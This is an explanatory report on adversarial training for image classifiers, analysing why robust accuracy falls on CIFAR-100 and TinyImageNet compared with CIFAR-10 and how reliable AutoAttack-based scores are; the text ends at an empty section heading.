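# Adversarial robustness with many classes and few training examples

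## What is adversarial training, and which benchmarks test it with many classes and few images?

Adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers resistant to small, deliberate changes in their input. An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. A network can be very accurate on ordinary photographs and still mislabel one that has been altered too slightly for a viewer to notice. Such an altered picture is called an adversarial example. Adversarial training generates these examples while the network is still learning and trains it to label them correctly. Stronger attacks have broken many other defences, but *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) lists adversarial training among the few that remain.

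### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image network of the time, correctly labelled a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. When the researchers added a faint pattern of noise, it labelled the image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence (the radiology review *Convolutional neural networks* reprints the images with these figures). The noise changed each colour value by 0.007 on GoogLeNet's number scale, which is about one step of an 8-bit colour value.

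The pattern looks like random noise, but Goodfellow and his co-authors calculated it. For every colour value in the picture, they computed whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, and then moved it slightly in that direction. Their explanation of why this works is that many small changes add up. If part of a network computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have an average size of m, then shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn. A colour image of 32×32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a shift of 8/255 in each changes the sum by about 96m, as much as moving 96 typical inputs across their whole range. Random noise of the same size changes the sum much less, because its effects mostly cancel out.

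Adversarial examples and random noise also differ in their effect when used for training. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network that misclassified 89.4% of adversarial digits. Adding random noise of the same size to the training images hardly helped (86.2% errors in one version, 90.4% in another), but training on adversarial examples cut the error rate to 17.9%.

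Any such experiment has to specify what the attacker may do. The perturbation δ is the list of changes to all the colour values, and its ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change. The usual rule is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation budget. With ε = 8/255, the attacker may change every colour value at once, but each by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale.

The rule assumes that nothing inside the box changes what the picture shows, which seems mostly right. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people attacked images from the CIFAR-10 dataset and estimated that the original label no longer fits about one in ten. The figure is rough because they had only three participants, but it suggests that the practical ceiling for accuracy under attack on this dataset is closer to 90% than 100%.

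### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network does on image x with correct label y; the usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside this objective:

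min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network: it holds the weights fixed and looks for the permitted perturbation that maximizes the loss. The outer minimum adjusts the weights to reduce that worst-case loss. If the true worst-case loss on an image is close to zero, no perturbation inside the box can fool the network on that image, whatever method the attacker uses. The formula therefore describes a guarantee, whereas earlier defences mostly targeted particular attacks.

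In practice, nobody can solve either half exactly. The loss has many local peaks inside the box, and an attack may stop at a low one. Mądry and his co-authors tested how much this matters by restarting their attack from 100,000 random points around each image they examined. The peaks it reached were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no outliers. They inferred that other gradient-based attacks are unlikely to find a much higher loss than theirs does. For the outer half, they relied on Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient of the loss at the worst-case image gives a valid direction for improving the whole objective. Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, because their functions have kinks and the attack finds only an approximate maximum, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training. So in practice, adversarial training provides good evidence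 of resistance to known kinds of attack rather than the guarantee in the formula.

Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs to be larger to be robust than to classify ordinary images accurately. Small networks trained against a strong attack predicted a single class for every image. For CIFAR-10, they made the layers of their network ten times wider. Most later work uses similar WideResNets, with names such as WRN-28-10, which means 28 layers deep and 10 times the standard width.

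### One PGD step, and an iteration with ten

The attack in question is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (On the attacker's side it is really an ascent, because the loss goes up.) Starting from a random point x′ in the box, it repeats one update:

x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇ L(θ, x′, y)) )

First, one forward and one backward pass through the network compute the gradient ∇L, which gives, for each colour value, the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose. The sign function then keeps only the sign of each rate, so every value moves up or down by the same step α. Finally, the projection Π moves any value that has left the box back to the nearest edge.

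For example, with a budget of 8, a colour value of 120 may range from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 125 and the gradient there is positive, a step of 2 takes it to 127. If the gradient is positive again, the second step would take it to 129, but the projection returns it to 128. It stays at 128 until the gradient changes sign.

Bartoldson and his co-authors say ten such steps are common practice for training on CIFAR-10, and their own recipe uses α = 2/255. Ten steps of that size total 20/255, and the box is 16/255 wide, so a colour value can cross it in eight steps. In each training iteration, the program draws a batch of images, gives each a random offset within the box and runs ten PGD steps with the weights frozen. It then updates the weights once, using the attacked images. It discards those images because the network will have changed by the time the same photographs come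 up again, making the old perturbations out of date.

A single large step would take much less computation. Mądry and his co-authors tried this and found that, with large perturbation budgets, the network overfits to the narrow set of examples that one step produces and has no robustness against PGD.

The ten steps make training take about ten times as long. Each step needs its own forward and backward pass, which takes about as much compute as a normal weight update, so Shafahi and colleagues estimate that K-step training takes roughly K + 1 times as much compute as ordinary training, or eleven times for ten steps. Bartoldson and colleagues counted more finely. An ordinary iteration takes about as much compute as three forward passes, because the backward pass counts as two. An attack step needs gradients for the image but not for the weights, so it counts as only two forward passes, and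 ten steps count as 20. The remaining work, with the TRADES loss described below, adds seven, for a total of 27, or nine times the ordinary amount. Measured times roughly agree with these estimates. Shafahi and colleagues report 5,418 minutes for seven-step training on CIFAR-10, against 780 for ordinary training. They also proposed a faster method, which reuses the gradients of the weight update to alter the images, and it reached similar robustness in 785 minutes. The ten-step method has nevertheless remained the common one.

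### The TRADES loss

Adversarial training takes longer than ordinary training and also lowers accuracy on unmodified images. In the same experiments by Shafahi and his co-authors, an ordinary network correctly classified 95.0% of unmodified CIFAR-10 test images and 0% after a 20-step PGD attack. The adversarially trained network correctly classified 87.3% of the unmodified images and 45.8% after the attack.

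Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned this exchange into something one can adjust. They began by splitting the error under attack into two parts. One part is the ordinary error on unmodified images. The other, the boundary error, is the share of images that the network gets right but that lie so close to its decision boundary that a permitted perturbation can push them across. Their loss, TRADES, has a term for each:

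L(θ, x, y) + β · max_{‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε} KL( p(x′) ‖ p(x) )

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities that the network gives for image x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one such list is from another. It equals zero when they agree. (Zhang and his co-authors wrote the weight as 1/λ and allowed the two images to swap places in the second term; the form with β and KL follows *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020).)

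The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any change of prediction under attack. It does not use the correct label y, so unlabelled images can contribute to it. However, the second term would be zero for a network that returned the same probabilities for every image, and a very large β pushes training towards that useless kind of stability.

β sets how much clean accuracy the trainer will give up for robustness. Zhang and colleagues measured this tradeoff for a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10 with a 20-step PGD attack. At β = 0.1, it scored 91.3% on clean images and 26.5% under attack. At β = 1 the figures were 87.0% and 44.7%, and at β = 5 they were 81.7% and 50.6%. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 therefore added about eighteen points of robust accuracy and lost about four points of clean accuracy, while raising it from 1 to 5 added only about six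 and lost more than five. Later recipes tend to use a β of around 5 or 6. A gain in robust accuracy means little unless clean accuracy is reported with it, because raising β alone can increase robust accuracy while lowering clean accuracy.

### How researchers score robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Robust accuracy cannot be computed exactly for networks of useful size, so researchers attack each test image and count how many are still classified correctly. The result is an upper bound, which is too high when the attack is weak. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and his co-authors scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

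The standard test is now AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines two forms of PGD that set their own step size, an attack that searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and an attack that uses no gradients. The targeted attacks try nine wrong classes per image. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but two, and the drop exceeded ten points for 13.

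*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack to make results comparable. If someone finds a stronger attack on a model, the leaderboard also shows the model's lower accuracy under that attack. It excludes some defences, such as classifiers with random components, because they tend to make standard attacks fail without making the network much more robust. It also marks entries trained on extra data, which Croce and colleagues regard as a clear advantage.

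### The four datasets

RobustBench covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, has no leaderboard there, and its results come from individual papers.

| Dataset | Classes | Training images per class | Training images in all | Resolution | Usual ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 32×32 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 500 | 50,000 | 32×32 | 8/255 |
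| TinyImageNet | 200 | 500 | 100,000 | 64×64 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 732 to 1,300 | 1,281,167 | varies by model | 4/255 |

The CIFAR figures come from *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, the web page of Krizhevsky, who helped make both CIFAR datasets. The TinyImageNet figures come from Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet*. ImageNet's 2017 challenge page gives the range of images per class.

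If a method does worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, comparing the two benchmarks cannot show whether the cause is the larger number of classes or the smaller number of examples in each. Both benchmarks have the same image size, the same attack budget and the same origin in a larger collection of tiny photographs. Both also have 50,000 training images, so CIFAR-100, with ten times as many classes, has a tenth as many examples per class.

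CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also differ in how similar their classes are. Krizhevsky describes the CIFAR-10 classes as completely mutually exclusive, and most, such as ship, frog and airplane, are easy to tell apart. CIFAR-100 sorts its classes into 20 superclasses of five related classes each. One superclass consists of maple, oak, palm, pine and willow trees.

TinyImageNet and ImageNet do not resolve the question. TinyImageNet has twice as many classes as CIFAR-100 and the same 500 training images per class, which would make for a useful comparison if the images and their resolution were also the same. ImageNet has far more classes and more images per class, but its usual perturbation budget is half as large.

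Adversarial training does much worse with 100 or 200 classes and 500 images per class than with ten classes and 5,000 images per class. How much do the number of classes, their similarity, the shortage of examples and the way researchers score robustness each contribute to this difference? How much can the proposed remedies reduce it?

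## How far does robust accuracy fall, and do new methods gain less?

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 is about 31 points lower than the best on CIFAR-10. As of April 2026, the top network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard scores 73.71% at ε = 8/255, and the top one on its CIFAR-100 leaderboard scores 42.66%. Neither list has an entry from after 2024.

The CIFAR-10 record took a larger model and more training than the CIFAR-100 record. Bartoldson and colleagues set the CIFAR-10 record with a WRN-94-16, which they trained for 10,000 epochs using 300 million images generated by a diffusion model. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) set the CIFAR-100 record in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* with a WRN-70-16, 50 million generated images and 2,000 epochs. An epoch here is 50,000 images, the size of the original training set. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets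 on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that Bartoldson and colleagues ran no experiments on CIFAR-100.

Wu and colleagues report higher scores on both datasets, though their networks are not on the leaderboards. They replaced the WideResNet with a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other. Their largest transformer scored 74.97% on CIFAR-10 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100, so the difference is still about 31 points.

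*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Kai Wang, 2026) reports a higher figure for CIFAR-10, 76.4%, after replacing the last layer of Bartoldson and colleagues' network. The usual last layer computes a weighted sum of the network's features for each class. The replacement picks the class whose typical features are closest to those of the image. It estimates the typical features partly from the other test images in the same batch, so the label for one image depends on which images accompany it. The method also makes abrupt choices that leave gradient attacks without a useful direction, so the evaluation needed its own attack procedure, which used fewer steps and only a quarter of the test images. I wouldn't rank the result against RobustBench scores. On CIFAR-100, the best network with the new layer got 43.1%, which is in any case below the transformer's score.

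Researchers often test new ideas on smaller networks, which score much lower. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds a module to a WRN-34-10 and, with one of its training methods, reports 51.62% on CIFAR-10 and 27.68% on CIFAR-100.

### One recipe on three datasets

Comparing datasets is fairer when the training method stays the same. Wang and colleagues trained WideResNets with the TRADES loss and generated images on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Newer work has overtaken some of their 2023 scores, but their conditions match more closely across datasets than those behind the record scores.

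| Dataset | Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust as a share of clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% | 76% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 75.22% | 42.67% | 57% |
| TinyImageNet | WRN-28-10 | 1 million, generator trained on ImageNet | 65.19% | 31.30% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12% | 63.35% | 70% |
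| CIFAR-100 | WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 68.06% | 35.65% | 52% |
| TinyImageNet | WRN-28-10 | 1 million, generator trained on TinyImageNet | 53.62% | 23.40% | 44% |

The last column gives the share of correct answers that stay correct under attack. In the best run on each dataset, AutoAttack overturns 24 of every 100 correct answers on CIFAR-10, 43 on CIFAR-100 and 52 on TinyImageNet. When there are more classes and fewer examples, the networks recognise fewer images, and the answers they do get right are easier to overturn.

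The best TinyImageNet score used a generator trained on all of ImageNet, which contains far more real photographs than TinyImageNet. When Wang and colleagues trained the generator on TinyImageNet alone, robust accuracy was 23.40%, barely above the 21.56% of an earlier network that used no generated images. The last three rows of the table therefore give the closest comparison across datasets, because they share the same network, number of generated images, batch size and 400 epochs of training. However, the researchers set β, the weight that TRADES puts on stability under attack, to 8 on TinyImageNet and 5 on the other two datasets.

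Few papers report TinyImageNet scores. *Robust Alignment* (2026) uses CIFAR-100 to compare nine recent methods for balancing clean and robust accuracy, partly because most of the nine papers have no TinyImageNet results.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training seems to reduce clean accuracy more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured this drop for the models on RobustBench by comparing each model's clean accuracy with the published figure for an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture. Many architectures have no such figure, so Bunzel substituted a related architecture for those.

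| Dataset | Mean cost, all matched models | Mean cost, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.6 points (96 models) | 7.9 points (41 models) |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.5 points (38 models) | 14.0 points (10 models) |
| ImageNet | 8.5 points (30 models) | 8.5 points (30 models) |

The mean drop of 17.5 points for CIFAR-100 looks too high, apparently because of an error in the substitutions. Bunzel lists one WRN-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy as 20.21 points below its reference, which implies that the reference network scores 95.34%, the figure *VanillaBench* gives for a WRN-40-8 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary WRN-28-10 scores only 80.75%. The largest drop in the CIFAR-100 results, 34.48 points, is also exactly the difference between 95.34% and the 60.86% of another WRN-70-16 on the leaderboard. If all six single WRN-70-16 networks there have this reference, replacing it with 80.75%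 would reduce the mean drop to about 15 points. The 14.0-point drop from exact matches is more reliable, although it is based on only ten models.

Even so, the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-100 is nearly twice that on CIFAR-10. The drop on ImageNet is smaller, but it is not comparable because the perturbation budget there is also smaller.

Bunzel's reference figures also allow a rough breakdown of the gap in robust accuracy between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. An ordinary WRN-28-10 scores 96.0% on CIFAR-10 and 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so about 15 points of the gap exist before any adversarial training. Wang and colleagues adversarially trained this architecture on each dataset with 50 million generated images for 1,600 epochs. Their clean accuracy was 92.27% on CIFAR-10 and 72.58% on CIFAR-100, which is 3.7 and 8.2 points below the ordinary network and adds about 4 points to the gap. AutoAttack lowered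 accuracy by another 25.1 and 33.8 points, to 67.17% and 38.83%, which adds about 9 more points and brings the gap to 28.

By this count, more than half of the gap comes from the ordinary difficulty of learning to distinguish 100 classes from 500 examples each. The count slightly understates the harm from adversarial training, for two reasons. A network on CIFAR-100 has fewer correct answers to lose, so an equal loss in percentage points would be a larger share of them. Also, only the robust networks were trained with generated images, which probably raised their clean accuracy and hid some of the loss.

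### Do new methods gain less on CIFAR-100?

Bunzel writes that progress on CIFAR-100 "has been much slower". *VanillaBench* supports this with the larger loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, but a gap at one point in time doesn't show how fast methods are improving. Its year-by-year results cover CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not CIFAR-100. In robust accuracy, some methods gain less on CIFAR-100 and others gain more.

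The biggest improvement on both datasets came with generated images. A WRN-70-16 from 2020, trained on the original images alone, scores 57.14% on CIFAR-10 and 30.03% on CIFAR-100. With 50 million generated images, Wang and colleagues raised these scores to 70.69% and 42.67%. Whether CIFAR-100 gained less depends on how one measures the gain:

| Measure of the gain | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
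| Percentage points | 13.6 | 12.6 |
| Relative to the starting score | 24% | 42% |
| Share of the remaining error removed | 32% | 18% |

The relative gain makes any improvement from a low starting score look large. The share of error removed has the opposite bias, because a network at 30% has 70 points of error left and a network at 57% has only 43. CIFAR-100 therefore appears to lag in the third row but not in the second. I would mostly go by the points gained, which count how many more test images in every hundred withstand the attack, and on that measure the two datasets are almost level. The odds of a correct answer under attack, which treat successes and failures alike, also rose by similar factors, 1.8 on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on CIFAR-100.

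Another problem with using the share of error removed is that 100% robust accuracy may not be attainable. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws that predict robust accuracy from network size and the amount and quality of the data, and on CIFAR-10 these level off near 90%. Measured against that ceiling, the gain on CIFAR-10 closes 41% of the remaining gap instead of 32%. They give no ceiling for CIFAR-100, but if it is far below 100%, the 18% figure for CIFAR-100 is too low as well.

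Besides using generated images, the newer networks trained for 2,000 epochs instead of the 2020 network's 200, with batches twice as large. On CIFAR-10 at least, longer training doesn't help without more data. Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on the original images for 400 and for 800 epochs, and the best versions from the two runs reached 54.57% and 53.13%. They also report an intermediate step for the WRN-70-16, with 1 million generated images and 400 epochs, which added 8.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.7 on CIFAR-100. Increasing this to 50 million images and 2,000 epochs added another 5.2 and 4.0 points. CIFAR-100 therefore gained about as much as CIFAR-10 from the first step and slightly less from the second.

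Using better generated images, rather than more of them, raised robust accuracy much more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. An earlier WRN-70-16, trained with 1 million images from an older diffusion model, scored 64.20% on CIFAR-10 and 34.64% on CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues used almost the same training procedure with 1 million images from a newer model and half as many epochs. They gained 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on CIFAR-100, and the CIFAR-100 gain is larger on all three measures. However, the generated images also improved more for CIFAR-100. Their FID, a score of how closely generated images match real ones (lower is better), fell from 5.58 to 2.09 on CIFAR-100 but only from 3.28 to 1.82 on CIFAR-10.

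Methods that use no extra data tell a similar story. Ten of them appear on both leaderboards with a WRN-34-10. Three of the ten score between 3 and 6 points below AWP, a method from 2020, on CIFAR-10. The table lists AWP and the six that beat it on both datasets:

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP (adversarial weight perturbation, 2020) | 85.36% | 56.17% | 60.38% | 28.86% |
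| LTD (low-temperature distillation, 2021) | 85.21% | 56.94% | 64.07% | 30.59% |
| LAS-AT (learnable attack strategy, 2022) | 84.98% | 56.26% | 64.89% | 30.77% |
| DAJAT (an augmentation strategy, 2022) | 88.71% | 57.81% | 68.75% | 31.85% |
| Training for large perturbation bounds (2022) | 85.32% | 58.04% | 65.73% | 30.35% |
| DKL (decoupled Kullback–Leibler loss, 2024) | 85.31% | 57.09% | 65.76% | 31.91% |
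| Data filtering (2024) | 86.54% | 57.30% | 64.32% | 31.13% |

Compared with AWP, the oldest method in the table, the other six gain an average of 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on CIFAR-100. Five of the six gain more on CIFAR-100, whether the gain is measured in points, relative to the starting score, or as a share of the remaining error. The exception is training for large perturbation bounds, which gains 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on CIFAR-100. Selection may contribute to this pattern, because RobustBench lists 98 robust models for CIFAR-10 and only 38 for CIFAR-100. A method that did well on CIFAR-10 and badly on CIFAR-100 might not have been listed for CIFAR-100.

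The six later methods' gains on CIFAR-100 seem to come mostly from recognising the images better. In the table, they all classify more unmodified CIFAR-100 images correctly than AWP does, by 4 to 8 points, and robust accuracy rose in proportion. The share of correct answers that survive the attack has hardly changed across the seven networks, at 46% to 49% on CIFAR-100 and 65% to 68% on CIFAR-10. Generated images raised this share as well. Between the 2020 WRN-70-16 and the one trained with 50 million generated images, it rose from 67% to 76% on CIFAR-10 and from 49% to 57% on CIFAR-100.

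More recent additions to strong networks look less favourable for CIFAR-100. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) added a loss term that pulls the classifier's internal features towards those of a diffusion model. With 1 million generated images on each dataset, a WRN-28-10 gained 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on CIFAR-100. When the CIFAR-10 networks had 20 or 50 million generated images and the CIFAR-100 networks still had 1 million, the WRN-28-10 gained 0.55 points on both datasets, and a vision transformer gained 0.72 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on CIFAR-100. That comparison favours CIFAR-100, because the method helps less when data are plentiful. On CIFAR-10, it added 2.4 points to a WRN-34-10 trained without generated images.

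Kai Wang's replacement for the last layer gained less on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 by every measure. It added 2.2, 1.6 and 5.6 points of robust accuracy to three published CIFAR-10 models, and 0.8, 0.4 and 1.8 to their CIFAR-100 counterparts (the third pair used different networks on the two datasets). The new layer also lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 to 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 but by almost nothing on CIFAR-100, so part of the larger gain on CIFAR-10 may come from giving up clean accuracy. Having many classes also handicaps the method, because it estimates typical features from the images in a batch, and a batch of the same size has a tenth as many images per class with 100 classes as with ten.

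The transformers of Wu and colleagues are the clearest case of a smaller gain in robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Their mid-sized transformer, trained on the same 50 million generated images and for the same 2,000 epochs as the WRN-70-16, beat it by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and by less than 0.1 on CIFAR-100. Their largest one, trained for much longer, beat it by 4.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 on CIFAR-100. Part of that difference again comes from unequal training, since the largest model trained for 10,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 6,000 on CIFAR-100. Its clean accuracy was 2.5 points higher than the WideResNet's on CIFAR-10 and 7.2 points higher on CIFAR-100, at 82.45%. But on CIFAR-100, AutoAttack overturns 47 of every 100 correct answers it gives, compared with 43 for the WideResNet.

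## Are robustness scores reliable when there are many classes?

A robust accuracy score can be too high if the attack missed a perturbation that would have fooled the network, or too low if the attack changed what the picture shows and the network correctly changed its answer. Either error could grow with the number of classes.

### Nine wrong classes out of 99

Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are targeted, meaning that each run tries to raise the logit of one wrong class above that of the correct class. (Logits are the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities.) Croce and Hein targeted the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the unmodified image. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes, so the targeted attacks try all of them. On CIFAR-100 they try nine of 99, and on TinyImageNet nine of 199.

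The limit saves computation. One of the two attacks, the smallest-change attack FAB, also has an untargeted form that needs the gradient of every logit at every step. Its time and memory use therefore grow with the number of classes, which Croce and Hein found prohibitive on CIFAR-100. With a fixed number of targets, time and memory use no longer depend on the number of classes.

AutoAttack's other two attacks accept any wrong class, so they could in principle reach the remaining 90, but they are weaker. On one CIFAR-100 network that Croce and Hein tested, the two untargeted attacks left robust accuracy at 33.0% and 34.3%, while the targeted ones lowered it to 28.5% and 28.7%. All four together gave 28.4%, so almost all of the result came from the targeted attacks. One of the untargeted attacks uses the cross-entropy loss, which may partly explain the gap. The gradient of this loss weights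 each wrong class by its current probability, so a class with a probability near zero hardly affects the first steps. If that class is the easiest to reach, AutoAttack may miss it and count the image as robust.

### Choosing targets by distance

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, choose the targets differently. They estimate how far the image is from being classified as each wrong class j, and attack the nearest classes first:

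score_j = (z_ℓ − z_j) / ‖∇z_ℓ − ∇z_j‖

Here z_ℓ is the logit of the class the network currently predicts, z_j is the logit of the wrong class, and the gradients are taken with respect to the image. The class with the lowest score is the best target.

For a linear classifier, the rule follows in a few lines. Each logit is z_i = w_i·x + b_i, so its gradient is w_i everywhere. A perturbation δ brings class j level with class ℓ when

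(w_j − w_ℓ)·δ = z_ℓ − z_j

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the left side is at most ‖w_j − w_ℓ‖ · ‖δ‖, and it reaches that value when δ points in the direction of w_j − w_ℓ. The shortest perturbation that works therefore has length (z_ℓ − z_j) / ‖w_j − w_ℓ‖, which is the score. The numerator is class ℓ's lead over class j, and the denominator is the most that lead can shrink per unit of perturbation length.

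Suppose an image consists of two values, x₁ and x₂, both zero, and the logits are 5 for maple, 4 + x₁ for oak and 3 + 4x₂ for pine. The classifier predicts maple, with oak as the runner-up. Oak trails by 1 and gains 1 per unit of x₁, so its score is 1/1 = 1. Pine trails by 2 but gains 4 per unit of x₂, so its score is 2/4 = 0.5. If the attacker may change each value by up to 0.6, oak can reach only 4.6, but pine can reach 5.4 and overtake maple. An attack that targets only the runner-up would fail, and the evaluation would wrongly count the image as robust.

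The derivation measures perturbations by their ℓ2 length. With an ℓ∞ budget, the same argument puts the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w_j − w_ℓ in the denominator, so the ranking is only approximate on these benchmarks. Real networks are not linear either, though Melamed and her co-authors found that robust networks behave almost linearly over the short distance to an adversarial example. The ranking still found targets that AutoAttack had missed. For two ImageNet images on which AutoAttack failed, the target classes that succeeded ranked 18th and 52nd by logit.

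Such pictures are rare. On CIFAR-100, MALT computes the score for all 99 wrong classes and then attacks the best nine with one of AutoAttack's own methods:

| CIFAR-100 network | AutoAttack | MALT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16, 50 million generated images (2023) | 42.67% | 42.66% | 0.01 points |
| WRN-28-10, 50 million generated images (2023) | 38.83% | 38.79% | 0.04 points |
| WRN-28-10, DKL loss | 39.18% | 39.18% | 0 |
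| WRN-70-16, trained with extra data (2020) | 36.88% | 36.81% | 0.07 points |

The largest difference is seven of the 10,000 test images. Because the attack has a random element, Melamed and colleagues counted an image only if the attack succeeded when targeting a class outside AutoAttack's nine, to isolate the effect of the choice of targets. On ImageNet, where AutoAttack's targeted attacks leave out 990 wrong classes, the differences were just as small, at 0.02 to 0.06 points.

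MALT still attacks only nine classes per image, so an attack aimed at one of the other 90 might succeed. Trying them all would be feasible. A targeted attack takes 100 steps of two passes each through the network, so 90 more targets would add 18,000 passes for an image that withstands them all, about twice the 9,727 that AutoAttack uses. I expect this would find few more successful attacks, because MALT's successes on ImageNet cluster heavily on its first-ranked target. The limit on targets makes CIFAR-100 scores slightly too high, so removing it would widen the gap to CIFAR-10.

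### CIFAR-100 scores that fell under better attacks

A much larger error can arise when a defence interferes with the gradients that attacks rely on. MeanSparse, an operation added to a network after training, replaces a feature's value with the feature's average whenever the two are close. This is meant to remove small variations that an attacker could exploit. Adding it to the WRN-70-16 that holds the CIFAR-100 record raised the AutoAttack score from 42.67% to 44.78%. But the operation's output is constant wherever it returns the average, so the gradient there is zero. An attacker can avoid this by using a smooth approximation of the operation when computing gradients. With that change, RobustBench lists the network at 42.25%, slightly below its score without MeanSparse.

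The same thing happened on CIFAR-10, where MeanSparse's score fell from 75.28% to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's 73.71%. So the number of classes doesn't seem to have caused AutoAttack's error.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) made the most striking claim for CIFAR-100 in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. Their classifier looks at four copies of the image at different resolutions, with random noise and shifts, and combines predictions from several layers of the network. On 512 test images, they reported 48.16% robust accuracy without adversarial training and 51.28% with a little. The second figure was about nine points above the best score on the leaderboard, compared with about five points on CIFAR-10. They took the larger lead as a sign that their approach helps more on harder datasets.

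Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the version without adversarial training from the published code and attacked it in stages. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images per dataset:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
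| The same, computed on a copy that simply averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second adapted attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

With a hundred images, the margin of error is about seven points either way, which is far too small for the original claim to hold. The apparent advantage on CIFAR-100 also disappears.

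Fort found that a bug in the first version of this re-evaluation let perturbations exceed the budget. With attacks kept within the budget, *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reported a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. The figures in the table come from the corrected attack. Both results are far below the 42.66% achieved by the best adversarially trained WideResNet.

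The 51.28% version has not been independently tested, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan released neither the model nor its training code. Adversarial training probably gave it some real robustness. But its score comes from AutoAttack, which overstated the other version's robustness by 34 points, so the score is poor evidence that anyone has passed 50% on CIFAR-100.

Ordinary adversarially trained networks have no such components, and other attacks have lowered their scores much less. Of the 38 models on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, only four have a best known robust accuracy below their AutoAttack score. MeanSparse lost 2.53 points and the other three lost 0.11 or less. Some of the remaining 34 may not have been tested with a stronger attack. But AutoAttack and MALT agree on four plain WideResNets, which suggests that scores of this kind measure the success rate of known attacks to within a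 fraction of a point.

### Does the label still fit the attacked image?

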